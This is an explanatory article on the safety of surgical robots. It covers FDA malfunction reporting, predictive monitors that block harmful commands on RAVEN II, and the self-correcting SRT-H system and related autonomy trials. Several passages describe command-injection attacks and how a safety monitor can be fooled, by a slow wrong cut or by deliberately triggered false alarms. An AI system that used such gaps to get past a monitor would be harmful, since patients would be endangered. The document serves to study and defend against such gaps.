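Later studies are narrower. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2026 review, still treats the 2000–2013 study as the most comprehensive source. In *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) analysed 521 US reports on robotic hip replacement from 2017 to 2021. The reports described 546 separate events, and 304 of them (56 per cent) were hardware failures during surgery. Hip robots work on bone, so this proportion is weak evidence about robots that handle soft tissue.

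### Why the reports give no failure rate

A failure rate cannot be calculated from the FDA's database alone, because it has neither a complete count of failures nor a reliable count of operations. The database collects reports of suspected problems, and many problems are never reported. Manufacturers and distributors, which have an interest in how their products appear, filed about 98 per cent of the reports in the 2016 study.

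The reports amount to 0.46 malfunctions per 100 operations. Hospitals that published their own records averaged about 3 per 100, ranging from 0.4 to 8. At the average rate, 1.75 million operations would have produced about 52,000 malfunctions, more than six times the number in the database. Hospitals may count minor problems differently, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Reporting habits also change. The database received roughly 550 reports per 100,000 operations between 2004 and 2011, and about 1,000 per 100,000 in 2013. By then the manufacturer had changed how it reported broken instrument cables, and the FDA and the press had raised concerns about robotic surgery, so the increase doesn't show that the robots became less reliable.

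The number of operations is uncertain too. For some years, the researchers had to measure it from graphs in the manufacturer's presentations to investors. They treat their rates as lower bounds, and they warn against using the data to compare robotic with manual surgery.

The reports are more useful for identifying kinds of failure that designers should address. In one recall notice, the FDA describes a test that Intuitive introduced after screws in some da Vinci arms had failed. The test did not show technicians whether an arm had passed, and the company told hospitals to stop using the affected robots immediately.

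### Predicting a command's effect

If a surgical robot stops an instrument only after it jumps, the instrument may already have cut something. Alemzadeh and other researchers therefore worked on checking commands before they reach the motors. In *Targeted attacks on teleoperated surgical robots* (2016), which deals with attackers who insert harmful commands, they used RAVEN II, an open research robot for surgery.

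Limits on the motor command alone are not enough, because the same command can have different effects depending on how the arm is already moving. The monitor needs a dynamic model, a set of equations that predicts movement from the forces on the arm. In outline, such a check works like this:

1. It reads the arm's current position and speed.
2. It uses the model to calculate where the proposed command would take the instrument.
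3. If the predicted movement is too large or too fast, it blocks the command or substitutes a safer one.

For a simplified arm that moves in a straight line, the predicted distance is:

d = vt + Ft²/(2m)

Here v is the current speed, F the force from the motor, m the moving mass and t how far ahead the monitor predicts. Suppose a faulty command applies 20 newtons to a stationary arm with a moving mass of 1 kilogram. After 10 milliseconds, the arm has moved 1 millimetre and reached 0.2 metres per second. After 50 milliseconds, it has moved 25 millimetres. A monitor that reacts only once the instrument has moved 1 millimetre has to stop a moving arm, while one that predicts 10 milliseconds ahead can block the command before the arm starts.

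This check does not depend on why the command is wrong, so in principle it can catch a software fault as well as an attack. But it needs an accurate model. RAVEN II moves its joints through cables, which can stretch, so the motors' positions do not show exactly where the instrument is. The check also evaluates only the movement, so a slow, smooth cut through the wrong vessel would pass.

False alarms are more serious on a surgical robot than on a factory arm, because each one could freeze an instrument inside a patient. An attacker might trigger them deliberately. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026) continues the work on detecting inserted commands on the same robot.

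To recognise a surgical mistake, a monitor also has to interpret the scene. Researchers are beginning to train models to do this using recordings of operations. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset with about 20 hours of gallbladder procedures on pig tissue, includes both good technique and deliberate recoveries from errors, and its proposed uses include error recognition. SRT-H, an autonomous surgical system, already combines error recognition with control of the robot.

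### SRT-H corrects its own mistakes

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that carried out part of a gallbladder removal without human help. A surgeon normally clips shut the duct that carries bile and the artery that supplies the gallbladder, then cuts between the clips. The system did this on pig gallbladders outside the body.

The system has two learned models. A high-level model looks at the operation and writes instructions in ordinary language, and a low-level model turns these into movements. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the high-level model produces three things:

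- a task instruction, such as grabbing the gallbladder
- a corrective instruction, such as "move the right gripper away from me"
- a flag that determines which of the two the low-level model follows

The high-level model therefore acts as both a monitor and a fallback planner. SRT-H selects a correction when something goes wrong, whereas SAFE, the failure detector for learned policies, only raises an alarm. The team trained SRT-H to recover by deliberately putting the robot into bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and demonstrating the correction. In total, they recorded about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders.

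SRT-H then succeeded on all eight test gallbladders, none of which it had seen before. It completed 17 steps each time and corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*. That headline overstates the result, because the robot did not open the abdomen, separate the gallbladder from the liver or close the wound.

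Self-correction matters because small risks add up over a long procedure. If each of 17 steps succeeded 99 per cent of the time, the robot would complete all of them in only 84 per cent of procedures. If it could correct nine out of ten of its mistakes, that figure would rise to 98 per cent.

The project's videos show three errors being corrected: the gripper missed the gallbladder, the clip applier overshot its target, and the clip applier reached for both tubes at once. In each case the robot could still try again. It could not have reversed a cut through the wrong tube, so such errors have to be corrected before the scissors close.

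At 95 per cent confidence, eight successes in a row rule out only a true failure rate above about 31 per cent.

### Bleeding, breathing and live animals

Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that the team changed the robot's starting position and added blood-like dye. The dye tested whether SRT-H could handle tissue that looked unfamiliar, but not whether it could handle bleeding, because a gallbladder outside the body has no blood supply. In a patient, blood from a cut artery can quickly block the camera's view, and the robot would have to find and close the vessel before continuing.

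The trials also left out breathing, a sudden fall in blood pressure and patient movement. The reported changes were to the tissue and the starting position, not the robot's equipment, so the trials do not show what SRT-H would do if a gripper jammed or the camera failed halfway through a cut.

An earlier Johns Hopkins robot, STAR, operated autonomously on four live pigs in 2022. It needed specially marked tissue and followed a fixed plan, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*. *World First* (Cockerill, 2026) reports that surgeons controlled the humanoids that removed gallbladders from live pigs in 2026, so those operations are not evidence of autonomy.

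In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction*, Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) gave a learned policy a narrower task. The surgeon points to a section of bowel with one instrument, and the robot grasps that section, waits for the surgeon to take hold of the other end, pulls it straight and keeps it under tension. The policy completed 17 of 20 trials on a model of the abdomen and 12 of 15 on pig bowel outside the body. They also tested it in live pigs but describe those results as preliminary and give no success rate.

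Two general-purpose vision-language-action policies were also tested on the model, and neither completed a trial. One made "erratic and dangerous actions", and the other sometimes began to pull before it had a secure grip. Reviewers judged success from the final image of each trial, which could show whether the bowel was taut but not necessarily whether the robot had pulled too hard earlier.

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) goes further, with a learned policy that removed the appendix in live animals using two instruments. The researchers collected demonstrations from surgeons using ordinary hand-held instruments fitted with sensors, rather than a robot. Training first on tissue outside the body did not change any of the policy's decisions in the live animals. This is reason for caution about SRT-H, which was both trained and tested on such tissue.

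Autonomous robots already treat human patients, but within narrow limits. AquaBeam removes prostate tissue by following a plan the surgeon sets. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a 2026 review, cites a study of 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. On a scale from 0 (no autonomy) to 5 (full autonomy), 86 per cent were at level 1, where the robot only assists. Three reached level 3, and none in clinical use was at level 4 or 5.

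More autonomy also makes it harder for a surgeon to take over. A surgeon controlling a da Vinci knows what each instrument is holding when the robot stops, but one who has only been watching may have to work this out while the patient bleeds. Chinzei warns that operators can lose track of the situation in this way, as has happened in fatal aviation accidents. SRT-H accepts spoken corrections, which may be quick enough to redirect a gripper but not to control a bleeding artery. Before anyone uses such a system on patients, researchers would need to measure how quickly a supervising surgeon can take control mid-cut and how often the patient is harmed in the meantime.
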